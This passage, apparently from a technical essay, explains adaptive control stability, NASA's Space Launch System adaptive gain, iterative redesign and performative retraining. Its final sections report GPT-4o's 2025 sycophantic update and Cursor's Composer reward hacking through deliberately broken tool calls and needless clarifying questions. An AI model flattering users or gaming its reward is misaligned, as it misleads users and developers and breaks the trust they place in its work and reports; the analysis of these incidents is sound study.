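This is negative or zero for any θ* up to 10, so V falls at least as fast as in the original proof. With a cap of 0.8 and θ* = 2, the change is +1.2x², so the proof fails.

With several parameters, the set must also be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Suppose the parameters have reached the edge. Let n be the outward direction there, perpendicular to the edge and of length 1, and let v be the update the original law calls for. If v points outward, projection replaces it with v − (n·v)n. For an adaptation gain of 1, this changes the rate of V by

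−(n·v)·[n·(θ − θ*)]

The first factor in brackets, n·v, is positive because the update points outward. The set is convex, so all of it, including θ*, lies on the inner side of the plane that touches it at θ, and n·(θ − θ*) cannot be negative. Discarding the outward part of the update therefore never raises V.

If the allowed set is not convex, this can fail even with one parameter. Suppose the designer allows θ to lie between 0 and 0.8 or between 2 and 10, because values near 1 leave too little margin. The set contains many values that work, but a parameter that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.8 and stops there because it cannot cross the gap, and the plant diverges.

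*Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning* (Patil, 2026) combines projection and leakage for a neural network that learns a plant's behaviour while the plant runs. It defines θ* as the best set of weights within a ball and keeps the network's weights inside a slightly larger ball, so θ* is in the allowed set by definition. But θ* may still describe the plant imperfectly, and this approximation error enlarges every error bound in the paper.

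Each of Patil's weights can have a different adaptation gain, which complicates the projection. If Γ is the matrix of gains, the proof requires

(θ* − θ)ᵀ·Γ⁻¹·proj(v) ≥ (θ* − θ)ᵀ·v

where proj(v) is the update after projection, already multiplied by the gains. Ordinary projection, which drops the perpendicular part of the update, can violate this when the gains differ, so Patil's version measures distance with the same matrix Γ. Outside that adjustment, the inequality is the one-parameter argument again: the projected update must reduce V at least as much as the original would have.

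The leakage in Patil's law must outweigh the error from treating the network as locally linear in its weights. A network whose output curves more sharply as the weights change needs stronger leakage, which raises the minimum remaining error. Patil adds that without excitation, no law can locate the right weights more precisely than the allowed set does. Parameters can still drift inside their allowed set, as in the version of Rohrs' plant that never settled even though its feedback parameter had a limit.

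### Test signals and switching adaptation off

Åström's advice for poor data was to add a test signal or stop adapting. A test signal works for Anderson's plant because it makes a wrong estimate produce an error that shows which way to correct the estimate. The information gained is proportional to the square of the signal's amplitude, so if a paper mill halves the test signal to keep its sheets more even, parameter errors in the least-excited direction take four times as long to correct.

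In the drift example, a test signal makes the drift worse, because any variation in x makes θ climb faster. The designer therefore needs to know that the update law can use the extra variation, and which frequencies the model describes accurately.

Switching adaptation off stops the drift immediately and leaves an ordinary fixed controller. This is safe only if the current parameters are good and the plant stays roughly the same. If θ is frozen at 5 and the plant's growth constant rises from 1 to 6, a deviation doubles every 0.7 seconds until adaptation resumes. A supervisor that monitors only excitation might not restart adaptation in time, because a change in the constant can't be detected while the plant is at rest.

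### The adaptive gain in NASA's Space Launch System

NASA combined several of these repairs in the controller of the Space Launch System, the rocket that sent four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026 (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Artemis II launch marks new era in lunar exploration*, 2026). The main controller is conventional, and its settings follow a schedule worked out before launch. An adaptive part multiplies the main controller's commands by a gain k, with a separate k for pitch, yaw and roll. When k = 1, the main controller acts alone.

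The engineers had in mind particular lost rockets that such a gain might have saved, and VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023) name three of them in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*. One was a Conestoga, lost in 1995 after its designers got the frequency of a bending vibration wrong. The controller and the vibration reinforced each other, and the constant movement of the steering nozzle used up the hydraulic fluid.

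Orr and VanZwieten, in *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*, gave the original gain law. With the parameters from their simulations, it is

dk/dt = 500·e²·(2 − k)/1.5 − 50,000·y·(k − 0.5) − 0.05·(k − 1)

Here e combines the errors in angle and turning rate relative to a reference model, and y measures the power of fast oscillations in the steering command. The first term raises the gain when the rocket responds too weakly. The second lowers it when the controller is exciting a vibration or fuel slosh, an idea that goes back to the X-15's MH-96. The third is leakage, which pulls the gain back toward 1, its value in the fixed design. With no error and no oscillation, the gain's distance from 1 halves every 14 seconds.

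The law also keeps k between 0.5 and 2, because the first term is zero at k = 2, where the others can only lower the gain, and the second is zero at k = 0.5, where the others can only raise it. These limits match a standard requirement for launch vehicles that the fixed design should stay stable if its gain doubles or halves. Orr and VanZwieten let designers set the upper limit slightly above the rocket's expected stability limit, to leave more room in case the rocket responds more weakly than expected.

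Unlike the MH-96, the new controller starts from a gain that already works and returns to it. Its digital filters also do not saturate as the MH-96's electronics did. Hanson, Miller and colleagues point out in *Launch Vehicle Manual Steering with Adaptive Augmenting Control* that leakage toward 1 also makes a dead zone unnecessary, because it keeps changes to the gain small under ordinary conditions.

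Orr and VanZwieten simulated ten cases with the same adaptive settings. In one, they tripled the aerodynamic force turning the rocket off course and added a severe wind shear. The fixed controller lost control of the rocket, while the adaptive one raised the total gain to about 1.5 and kept control. In another, they lowered the frequency of the first bending vibration by 30 per cent and doubled its effect on the sensor. The fixed controller drove the vibration to the structure's load limit. When the adaptive controller came on ten seconds after liftoff, its gain fell almost to 0.5, and the rocket stayed stable.

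NASA later simplified the law. Apart from its filters and limits, the version that flew has the form

(1/c)·dk/dt = Kₑ·yₑ − Kₛ·yₛ − (k − 1)

where yₑ and yₛ are the error and oscillation signals, Kₑ and Kₛ are constants, and c sets the speed. The engineers replaced the original first-order response with a second-order filter, partly because the gain could oscillate when the law drove it against a limit. Wall, Orr and VanZwieten (2014), in *Space Launch System Implementation of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, also describe limits on how quickly the error and oscillation signals can move the gain, as protection against false readings. Engineers who retune a controller in separate steps limit the size of each redesign for a similar reason.

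VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall (2017), in *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control*, report a Lyapunov proof that covers the law's error and leakage terms but not its oscillation term. The team had to change the law to obtain the proof. For instance, the signal that drives the adaptation has to be the same one that the gain multiplies. With leakage, the proof guarantees only that the error ends up small, as in the drift example. The engineers examined the oscillation term with describing functions, the method that Orr's team used on the X-15.

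A loop that is stable at every constant gain between 0.5 and 2 can still become unstable if the gain varies at the wrong moments. As a separate check on the limits, the team calculated how much the gain could vary over time, in any pattern, without destabilising a rocket that behaved as expected. The test is cautious because it ignores the adaptive law and assumes the worst pattern.

In detailed simulations, adaptation let the rocket tolerate a gain error about 1.8 times as large as it could without adaptation. It also reduced the tolerance for delay by about 5 degrees, compared with a guideline of 30 degrees for that tolerance. The factor of 1.8 fell to about 1.4 while the controller was injecting test signals to measure the rocket's dynamics, because the adaptation was less sensitive then.

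In late 2013 NASA tried the software in about a hundred simulated ascents on an F/A-18 fighter programmed to respond in pitch like the much larger rocket. *In-Flight Suppression of a Destabilized F/A-18 Structural Mode*, by Wall, VanZwieten and colleagues, describes the most direct test, in which the team added a filter that made a 9.5-hertz vibration of the aircraft's own fuselage unstable. Without adaptation, the tail commands grew until the actuators reached their limits, and the pilot felt the vibration in the cockpit. Adaptation lowered the gain, and the oscillation was much smaller.

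With a second sensor, the instability was more severe. The gain dropped to its lower limit of 0.5 and kept rising briefly above it. In the team's simulations of the first sensor's test, such a cycle occurred because the oscillation term pushed the gain down and leakage pulled it back toward 1. A gain of 1 was unstable for this altered aircraft, so leakage toward the fixed design had the same fault as leakage toward zero in the drift example. The limits and the oscillation term kept the result tolerable.

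Pilots also flew 25 of the ascents by hand, because a pilot and an adaptive gain can both react to the same tracking error and overcorrect together. The flights were hard to compare because the pilots were adapting too. One pilot, flying the normal case with adaptation off, rated his first attempt as having divergent oscillations. He rated a later attempt as having only undesirable motions, and said this was partly due to how he had flown it.

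The rocket first flew on 16 November 2022, without a crew. VanZwieten and colleagues reported in 2023 that the gains stayed within 10 per cent of 1, except in yaw between 110 and 130 seconds after launch, when the two boosters were burning out unevenly. The yaw gain still remained within the range the simulations predicted. Roll showed more adaptation than expected during the core stage's flight, which the engineers traced to friction in the engine bearings. The flight was good evidence that the adaptive part changes little when the rocket is working normally. Nothing failed seriously enough to test whether it can prevent the loss of a rocket, so the evidence for that still comes from the simulations and the F/A-18.

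## Redesign and retraining on data from the previous version

Engineers can update a controller in rounds instead of continuously. They leave the controller fixed, record how the plant behaves under it, fit a model to the data, use the model to design a better controller, install it and repeat. Companies follow the same sequence when they retrain an AI product on its users' responses and then release the new version.

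Dehghani, Lanzon and Anderson (2004), in *An H1 algorithm for the windsurfer approach to adaptive robust control*, concede that a purist might not call this adaptive control, because the controller stays fixed while the engineers collect data. They see this as an advantage because a continuously adapting controller can pass through settings that destabilise the loop, whereas nearly all redesign schemes try to ensure that each new controller stabilises the plant. Ensuring this is difficult because engineers have to judge the new controller with a model they fitted under the old one.

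### Two plants that look alike until the gain rises

Anderson illustrates the problem with two plants:

1/(s + 1)  and  1/((s + 1)(0.1s + 1))

The second has an extra lag of a tenth of a second. Suppose that it is the real plant, that the first is the engineer's model, and that the controller multiplies the error by a gain K. With K = 1, the closed loops are

1/(s + 2)  and  10/(s² + 11s + 20)

If the target suddenly changes, the two outputs differ by at most 13 per cent of their final value, and by less than 1 per cent after the first second. If the sensor were slightly noisy, the engineer would have no reason to doubt the model.

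The engineer now raises K to 100. The model predicts 100/(s + 101), a smooth response that settles in about a twentieth of a second. The real loop is

1000/(s² + 11s + 1010)

Its damping ratio is 11/(2√1010), or about 0.17, where 0 means the oscillation never dies away and 1 means no overshoot. The output overshoots by 58 per cent and oscillates five times a second. A third lag of only a fiftieth of a second, which would be even harder to notice at K = 1, would make the loop unstable.

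With K = 1, the loop responds mainly to frequencies up to about 2 radians per second, where the extra lag delays a wave by 11 degrees. With K = 100, the real loop oscillates at about 31 radians per second, where the delay is 72 degrees. The old data contained little information about that frequency because the old controller hardly excited it.

A plant model is therefore reliable only for controllers close to the one that produced its data. Conversely, a model that looks poor by itself may be good enough under feedback. Under a constant input, the output of 1/(s + 1) settles while that of 1/s grows forever, but with K = 100 their closed loops are 100/(s + 101) and 100/(s + 100), which are almost identical. This is one reason to collect data with the controller connected. *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance* (Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne,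 1996) found that such data give the best controller when the model leaves nothing out. Cursor likewise prefers to train on data from the version it is about to update.

### Changing the controller in safe steps

A standard result, the small-gain theorem, limits how far the engineer can safely move without relying on the model. Let P be the real plant, C the current controller and Δ the change. Then

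1 + P(C + Δ) = (1 + PC)·[1 + Δ·P/(1 + PC)]

The current loop is stable, so for a constant Δ the new loop is also stable if the size of Δ·P/(1 + PC) stays below 1 at every frequency. The engineer can measure P/(1 + PC) on the running loop by adding small test waves to the control signal and comparing them with the output.

For Anderson's real plant with K = 1, the largest value is 0.5, so the engineer can raise the gain by anything less than 2. A jump to 100 is about fifty times too large. After moving to 3 and measuring again, the engineer can go to almost 7. The permitted step shrinks relative to the gain as the loop becomes more oscillatory. At K = 44 it is about half the current gain, and at K = 100 about a third. If the plant had the third lag, the loop would become unstable at K = 67, and the permitted steps would shrink towards zero as the gain approached that value. The calculation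 guarantees only stability, so the engineer still has to decide how much oscillation is acceptable.

"Windsurfing" uses small steps too, and checks performance as well as stability. Kosut (2001), in *Iterative Adaptive Control*, recalls that he learned to windsurf in Tahiti in 1984, mostly by falling off, and later discussed it with Anderson, a much better windsurfer. They thought that a beginner starts with gentle corrections and tightens control as experience extends to faster movements. Lee, Anderson and colleagues, in *A new approach to adaptive robust control*, developed this into a design method that widens the closed loop's bandwidth in stages. In Dehghani's version, the engineer takes the following steps:

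1. Fit a model to data from the running loop and choose a bandwidth well below the model's lowest resonance.
2. Design a controller for that bandwidth, and check on the model that it gives nearly the desired response without amplifying disturbances or control signals too much.
3. Install the controller and check that the real loop responds as the model predicts.
4. If both checks succeed, widen the bandwidth by 10 per cent and return to step 2. If either fails, discard the latest controller and fit a new model under the previous one.
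5. Stop if no further improvement is possible.

Dehghani and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot arm with three lightly damped vibrations, starting at a bandwidth of 0.1 radians per second. As they increased the bandwidth, the mismatch between the real and predicted loops rose slowly from about 0.33. At 1.0 radians per second it reached 0.470, just above the 0.468 they had accepted for the model at the start. They went back to the controller for 0.98 radians per second and added test waves near the three vibration frequencies. The new model's mismatch was 0.26.

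The 10 per cent step is an unproven rule of thumb. The check against the real loop also requires running the plant under a controller that the engineer may then reject. This is tolerable only because the step is small.

Kosut describes a way to reject some controllers without installing them. Take the recorded control signal u and output y, and ask what command r′ would have made a candidate controller C produce the same u. Since u = C(r′ − y), the answer is

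r′ = y + u/C

The engineer then tests the candidate, without a model of the plant, by comparing the recorded y with the response the loop should have had to r′. If the difference is too large, the engineer discards the candidate.

Suppose the record comes from Anderson's real plant at K = 1, the candidate is K = 100, and the desired response is the smooth one the model predicts. The candidate passes if the recorded command was a wave that repeats every six seconds, since the difference is about 0.1 per cent of r′, but fails if the wave repeats about five times a second, since the difference is then about 2.5 times r′. Kosut therefore guarantees nothing about a controller that passes except that the data have not ruled it out. His procedure returns to the best controller so far when no candidate looks likely to do better.

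Some designers prepare several models in advance, each with its own controller. A supervisor connects the controller whose model has best predicted recent measurements. This method can respond to a sudden change much faster than a series of 10 per cent steps. But if the models include both of Anderson's plants, sensor noise may determine which one appears to fit better at K = 1, and the supervisor may connect a controller that makes the real plant oscillate. Rapid switching also carries the same risk as the varying gain in NASA's rocket, even if each controller stabilises the plant on its own, so designers often enforce a minimum time between switches.

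The performance goal may be unachievable. *Challenges of Adaptive Control*, by Anderson and Dehghani, lists this as a difficulty for virtually any adaptive algorithm, because a designer who doesn't know the plant can't know what performance it can achieve. For example, part of the robot arm's response acts like a delay, which limits the bandwidth under any controller. The windsurfing procedure can signal that the goal is out of reach by stopping and keeping the last controller that passed. An algorithm without such a stop would keep adapting towards a bandwidth that the arm can't reach.

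### Retraining a model that changes its own data

Machine-learning researchers analyse a similar loop called performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) defines a prediction as performative if acting on it influences the outcome. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then retrains its model on the outcomes.

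Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that appears when the bank uses that model. Each retraining chooses new parameters that minimise the average loss on D(θ), where θ still denotes the old parameters. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model.

The simplest case has one parameter. Suppose the model predicts a single number θ, and the prediction shifts the average outcome to 1 + εθ. With squared loss, the best fit is the average, so

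next θ = 1 + εθ

| Retraining | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.2 | ε = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 5.37 | −0.49 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 26 | −2.4 |

For ε = 0.5, the predictions approach the stable point 1/(1 − ε), which is 2. For ε = 1.2, any rise in the prediction raises the outcome by more, so retraining never catches up. The formula still gives a stable point, −5, but retraining moves the predictions away from it. A negative ε describes self-defeating predictions, as when drivers crowd onto a road because an app predicted it would be clear. For ε = −1.2, each retraining overshoots the stable point and leaves the prediction farther from it than before.

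Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version. Retraining converges to a unique stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε bounds how far the data distribution moves for a given change in the parameters, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss (not the adaptation gain of earlier sections), and β bounds how fast the loss's gradient changes with the parameters or the data. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If the loss is half the squared error, γ and β are both 1, so the example meets the condition when |ε| < 1.

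The developer could also move only a fraction η of the way to the new fit each time. This multiplies the distance from the stable point by 1 − η(1 − ε). For ε = −1.2 and η = 0.5, the multiplier is −0.1, and the oscillation disappears within a few steps. For ε = 1.2, the multiplier is 1 + 0.2η, which exceeds 1 however small η is. With the MIT rule, too, slower adaptation helped in some cases and not in others.

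Galatolo and Lippi (2026), in *Autonomous Neural Adaptive Control as a Self-Consistent Transfer Operator*, derive a corresponding condition for a neural controller that learns while it runs a physical plant. Near an equilibrium, the plant and the weights converge at small enough learning rates if, when the weights are slightly displaced, the average gradient pushes them back. The calculation must include how the displaced controller changes the data. In the one-parameter example, that makes the push proportional to 1 − ε, not 1. They verify all their assumptions for a noisy oscillator controlled by a network that adapts only its final layer. Their theorem covers gradients averaged over all possible plant states, so updates from finite samples need further analysis.

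Besides a small ε, Perdomo's theorem also requires the loss to have some minimum curvature. If the loss is convex but lacks this curvature, retraining can alternate between two extremes forever, even for a tiny ε. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee is lost if any assumption fails. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the theorem does not cover retraining a language model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that, under strong feedback, a single stable model may not exist or may be prohibitively hard to compute. It proposes a stable mixture instead, which spreads deployment over several models.

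Developers can sometimes measure the feedback. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that two retrainings are enough in the simple linear case. In the middle column of the table, the prediction rises by 1 and then by 1.2, and ε is the ratio of the second change to the first. A developer who computes it can stop after the second retraining instead of the tenth. The method fails if users or the market also change between retrainings. Sampling error complicates it too, because, as *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) emphasises, uncertainty propagates round the loop. If each retraining adds an independent error with variance σ², the variance of θ builds up to σ²/(1 − ε²), which is 1.3σ² for ε = 0.5 and 5.3σ² for ε = 0.9.

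Hardt also proves that a penalty on large predictions can stabilise strong feedback. With a penalty of strength δ, the update becomes

next θ = (1 + εθ)/(1 + δ)

which converges if the size of ε is below 1 + δ. This works like leakage towards zero, and it likewise shifts the end point. For ε = 1.2, retraining ends at 1.25 with δ = 1 and at 3.3 with δ = 0.5. Projection would also stop the growth, but θ would end at whatever cap the developer chose.

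### A stable point need not be a good one

This problem arose in iterative control design in the 1990s. In *Optimality and sub-optimality of iterative identification and control design schemes*, Hjalmarsson, Gunnarsson and Gevers (1995) showed that some schemes may not reach even a local optimum when the model is simpler than the plant. Kosut explains that this is because each round finds the best model for data produced by the current controller, without considering how the next controller will change the data. When further rounds no longer change the model or controller, the model fits the data produced under that controller, but a different controller might still perform better.

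Perdomo and colleagues work out a similar example with a biased coin. A feature X is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and heads comes up with probability ½ + (μ + εθ)X, while the model predicts ½ + θX. Retraining settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), but the model with the lowest loss on the data it produces has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, these are 0.27 and 0.4. The larger θ exaggerates the bias, which makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. The expected squared error falls only slightly, from 0.179 to 0.170. The paper proves more generally that, with a strongly convex loss, the model that retraining settles on and the model with the lowest loss are close when the feedback is weak.

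Neither point is necessarily good for the people concerned. A bank's model can be accurate and stable even if the bank's interest rates cause the defaults it predicts. In the table's first column, the average outcome would be 1 without the model's influence and is 2 at the stable point. If the outcome is hours spent watching videos, the prediction error does not measure whether the extra hour benefited anyone.

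Hardt is more optimistic about rankings. He argues that retraining with a suitable penalty eventually ranks items by quality, even if a click depends 90 per cent on where a platform displays an item and 10 per cent on its quality. This holds when the feedback is equally strong for every item. Suppose item A has a quality of 1 and feedback of 0.5, while item B has a quality of 0.9 and feedback of 0.8. Without a penalty, retraining gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 4.5. With a penalty of δ = 1, the scores are 0.67 and 0.75, so the lower-quality item still ranks first. Hardt's formulas for uneven feedback allow for this, and uneven feedback seems likely on a real platform, where some items benefit more from exposure than others.

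### Language models trained on their own output

A language model can influence its training data more directly, by writing some of the text. Hardt analyses a model that repeatedly retrains on a mixture of real text and its own latest output. If 10 per cent of the mixture is real text, each round removes 10 per cent of the remaining difference between the model's word probabilities and those of the real text, so the difference halves in about seven rounds.

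Keeping all the old generated text makes the correction much slower. If real text is 10 per cent of what the developer adds each round and the developer discards nothing, the difference shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds raised to the power −0.1, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

These results assume unlimited data and a perfect fit. With finite samples, rare material can disappear. A phrase with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in a thousand samples, and a model that learns only from its own output may never recover it. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, tested repeated retraining on logic expressions that they could check automatically for correctness. The output remained correct but became less diverse, and fresh data slowed the loss of diversity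 but did not stop it.

An imperfect fit can also add the same small bias in every round. If each retraining adds a bias b and passes on a fraction λ of the existing bias, the total approaches b/(1 − λ). With 10 per cent real data, λ is 0.9 and the total approaches ten times the bias of a single round. Such a loop is stable, but its users would see the bias grow for dozens of rounds. This may help explain why GPT-2, an early and small language model, became more politically skewed with each cycle of training on its own output in Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification*. None of the three countermeasures tested stopped the skew from growing, even when they controlled the general loss of quality.

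Users add another loop, which Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) examine in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*. They consider a model that serves one group of users badly. Those users send fewer queries, so the next version has less data about them. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) summarises the finding as a systematic amplification of preference bias. Adaptive control has no close counterpart to this failure, because a burst supplies the data that correct the bad estimate behind it, while badly served users who leave supply no data.

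Developers often have people select the better outputs before retraining, but this selection can become part of the feedback loop. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models users whose preferences shift towards what the system shows them and who then choose the next training data. It also cites work on models trained on one another's output, where human selection can have a weaker effect than intended or the opposite effect.

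However, training on generated text does not always amplify a bias. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) measured how strongly two Llama models favoured their own summaries of news articles over those of other models. Their bias scores were 0.258 and 0.238 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on either human or generated text reduced the bias, though human text reduced it most. The experiment used prepared datasets, without users responding to each new version, so it is evidence about the effect of generated text but not about feedback from deployment.

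## How ChatGPT and Cursor were updated from user feedback

OpenAI and Cursor have both retrained released models on their users' reactions and described what went wrong. OpenAI updated its chatbot, ChatGPT, in occasional batches that people approved, while Cursor updated its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours. At both companies, training produced behaviour that raised the reward but that the company did not want.

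### OpenAI's update of April 2025

In April 2025 ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had since made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each update, engineers tested many small changes to the training separately, combined them in one new model and reviewed the result.

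The last stage of training was reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals scored each answer on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The resulting behaviour depends on how much weight each signal has.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. It also included changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data. The new model was sycophantic: it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

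In an invented example of how this can happen, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Three training changes each move 12 per cent of the total weight from the primary signal to user approval.

| Changes included | Weight on approval | Candid answer's reward | Flattering answer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
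| One | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Two | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Three | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Training favours the candid answer until all three changes are in place. Engineers who tested them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

OpenAI's diagnosis is plausible but provisional, since the company did not report retraining the model with one change left out. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The two explanations are compatible, because a thumbs-up or thumbs-down records how someone felt about an answer at that moment and cannot record whether the advice turned out well.

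### Good test results and a vague objection

Before release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran safety tests that could block a release, but these focused on harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

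The company then ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users received the new model and staff compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who received it seemed to like it. This was weaker evidence than it appeared, because the test measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which were now also part of the reward. Training on those clicks should raise approval whether or not the answers improve.

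The only warning came from experienced staff who had spent time talking to the model, some of whom said its behaviour felt slightly off. Their more specific concerns were about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few subjective impressions. It released the update and later called that "the wrong call".

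The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored it for two days, and by Sunday they could see the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew was a batch update, not continuous learning. People chose the reward, approved the release and decided to withdraw it, and the model did not retrain itself on users' reactions between those decisions. In control terms, OpenAI completed one round of redesign but made a larger change than its tests could assess, whereas the windsurfing approach to adaptive control proceeds in small steps.

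### Cursor's earlier system for code suggestions

The first model Cursor retrained on live user feedback was Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. Tab runs whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*. With Tab running this often, poor suggestions constantly interrupt the user, so Cursor wanted the model to learn when to suggest nothing.

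In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model earns more by making the suggestion only when p is above 25 per cent. GitHub's Copilot, a competing product, had used a separate filter in 2022 to hide suggestions with less than a 15 per cent chance of acceptance. Cursor trained the decision into the model that writes the suggestions.

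The training uses a policy gradient, which estimates how a small change in the weights would affect the average reward J:

∇J = average of R·∇log π(a|s)

Here s is the code the user is working on, a is the action the model took, π(a|s) is the probability that the model would take it, and R is the reward. Actions that earned a positive reward become more likely, and those that earned a negative one become less likely. The average must be taken over the current model's actions. Once the weights change, the old records contain too many actions that the new model seldom takes, so Cursor released each new version and collected fresh data from it. Each cycle took one and a half to two hours.

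The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. If the second figure is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). In that case, Tab had mostly stopped making suggestions that people would have rejected. That was the aim, but as ZenML also points out, it does not show that the suggestions themselves got better.

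### A new version of Composer every five hours

Composer does larger jobs than Tab. It reads files, runs commands and changes code across a project. Cursor does most of its training in simulated coding sessions, since a computer is fairly easy to simulate. The person directing the work is much harder to simulate, and Jackson and colleagues give this as the main reason for training on real use as well. In March 2026 they described the cycle:

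1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version, over billions of tokens (words or parts of words).
2. Cursor converts those responses into rewards.
3. Engineers calculate how to adjust all the model's weights and apply the changes, which produces a new checkpoint, or saved version.
4. They run the checkpoint through a set of tests to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, they release it, and the next cycle begins.

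Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about the model's output. The company, however, keeps the details of its reward secret.

Real use provides less information per task than simulation. In simulation, a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and engineers can compare the attempts. A real user sees one attempt, so a bad outcome may mean the model did poorly or just that the task was hard. Cursor therefore needs very large batches of data for each update. Failed attempts also do more harm in real use, because they spoil somebody's work. Cassano said that a model has to be good before users will work with it and provide feedback, so Cursor can use this method only to improve a model that already works.

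Cassano also said that Cursor was shortening the cycle "for stability" while it looked for the right training settings. The speed of adaptation depends on how far the weights move in each update as well as on how often the updates come, so a shorter cycle can still follow the advice from adaptive control to adapt slowly. Ten small updates, each based on fresh data, can move the model as far as one large update, and the developer can stop after any of them. Jackson and colleagues add that training on data from an older version makes it more likely that a behaviour will be pushed beyond the point where it helps.

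Jackson and colleagues reported that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent. These gains are modest and reported without margins of error, but Cursor has enough users to measure differences this small. It is harder to establish whether these measures capture what users need.

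### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer's training twice led to reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

Composer calls tools in a fixed format, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call from the training data. Composer then began issuing invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward.

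Training can encourage behaviour that it never scored. Suppose that success scores 1 and failure scores −1, and that a proper attempt at a hard task succeeds one time in five. Proper attempts then average −0.6, so training makes them less likely. The probabilities of all possible responses must add up to one, so broken calls become more likely, even though they received no score. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer broke the calls deliberately, but this effect doesn't require intent. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, they now score −1, which is lower than the average for a proper attempt.

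In the other hack, Composer learned to ask the user a clarifying question instead of making an edit that looked risky. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written.

Some questions are useful, and Cursor wanted Composer to ask them when a request was ambiguous. A suitable reward can produce this behaviour. If a good edit earns A, a bad edit costs C and a question earns nothing, editing pays better whenever the chance of a good edit exceeds

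C/(A + C)

With Tab's values, the threshold is 25 per cent. But because of a quirk in Composer's reward, the incentive never switched back in favour of editing. Jackson and colleagues do not describe the quirk, but a reward with A close to zero would have this effect, because the threshold would be close to 100 per cent. The proportion of responses containing edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

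This hack could have improved one of Cursor's A/B results. Suppose users make 100 requests, 80 routine and 20 risky, and keep 90 per cent of the routine edits and 40 per cent of the risky ones. They then keep 80 of the 100 edits. If Composer instead asks a question in response to half of the risky requests, it makes 90 edits and users keep 76, or 84 per cent. The share of edits kept rises, although users get less code they can use. The fall in dissatisfied follow-ups is some evidence against this explanation for Composer 1.5, since users who wanted code would probably object to unnecessary questions. Figures on how often Composer made edits, reported with the other results, would have been better evidence.

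### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that real-time training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, because it can exploit flaws anywhere in the system that collects and scores the data. But they argue that hacks are also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users trying to finish their work will notice when it doesn't help. Each attempted hack therefore, in effect, alerts the developers to a flaw they can fix.

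The argument depends on the reward capturing what users want. If it does, raising the reward must improve the model. Reward hacking occurs where it does not, as with Composer's questions. Users may well have found the questions annoying, but their annoyance did not reverse the incentive to ask them. Real use exposed the hack only because Cursor's staff were also watching the editing rate, which was separate from the reward.

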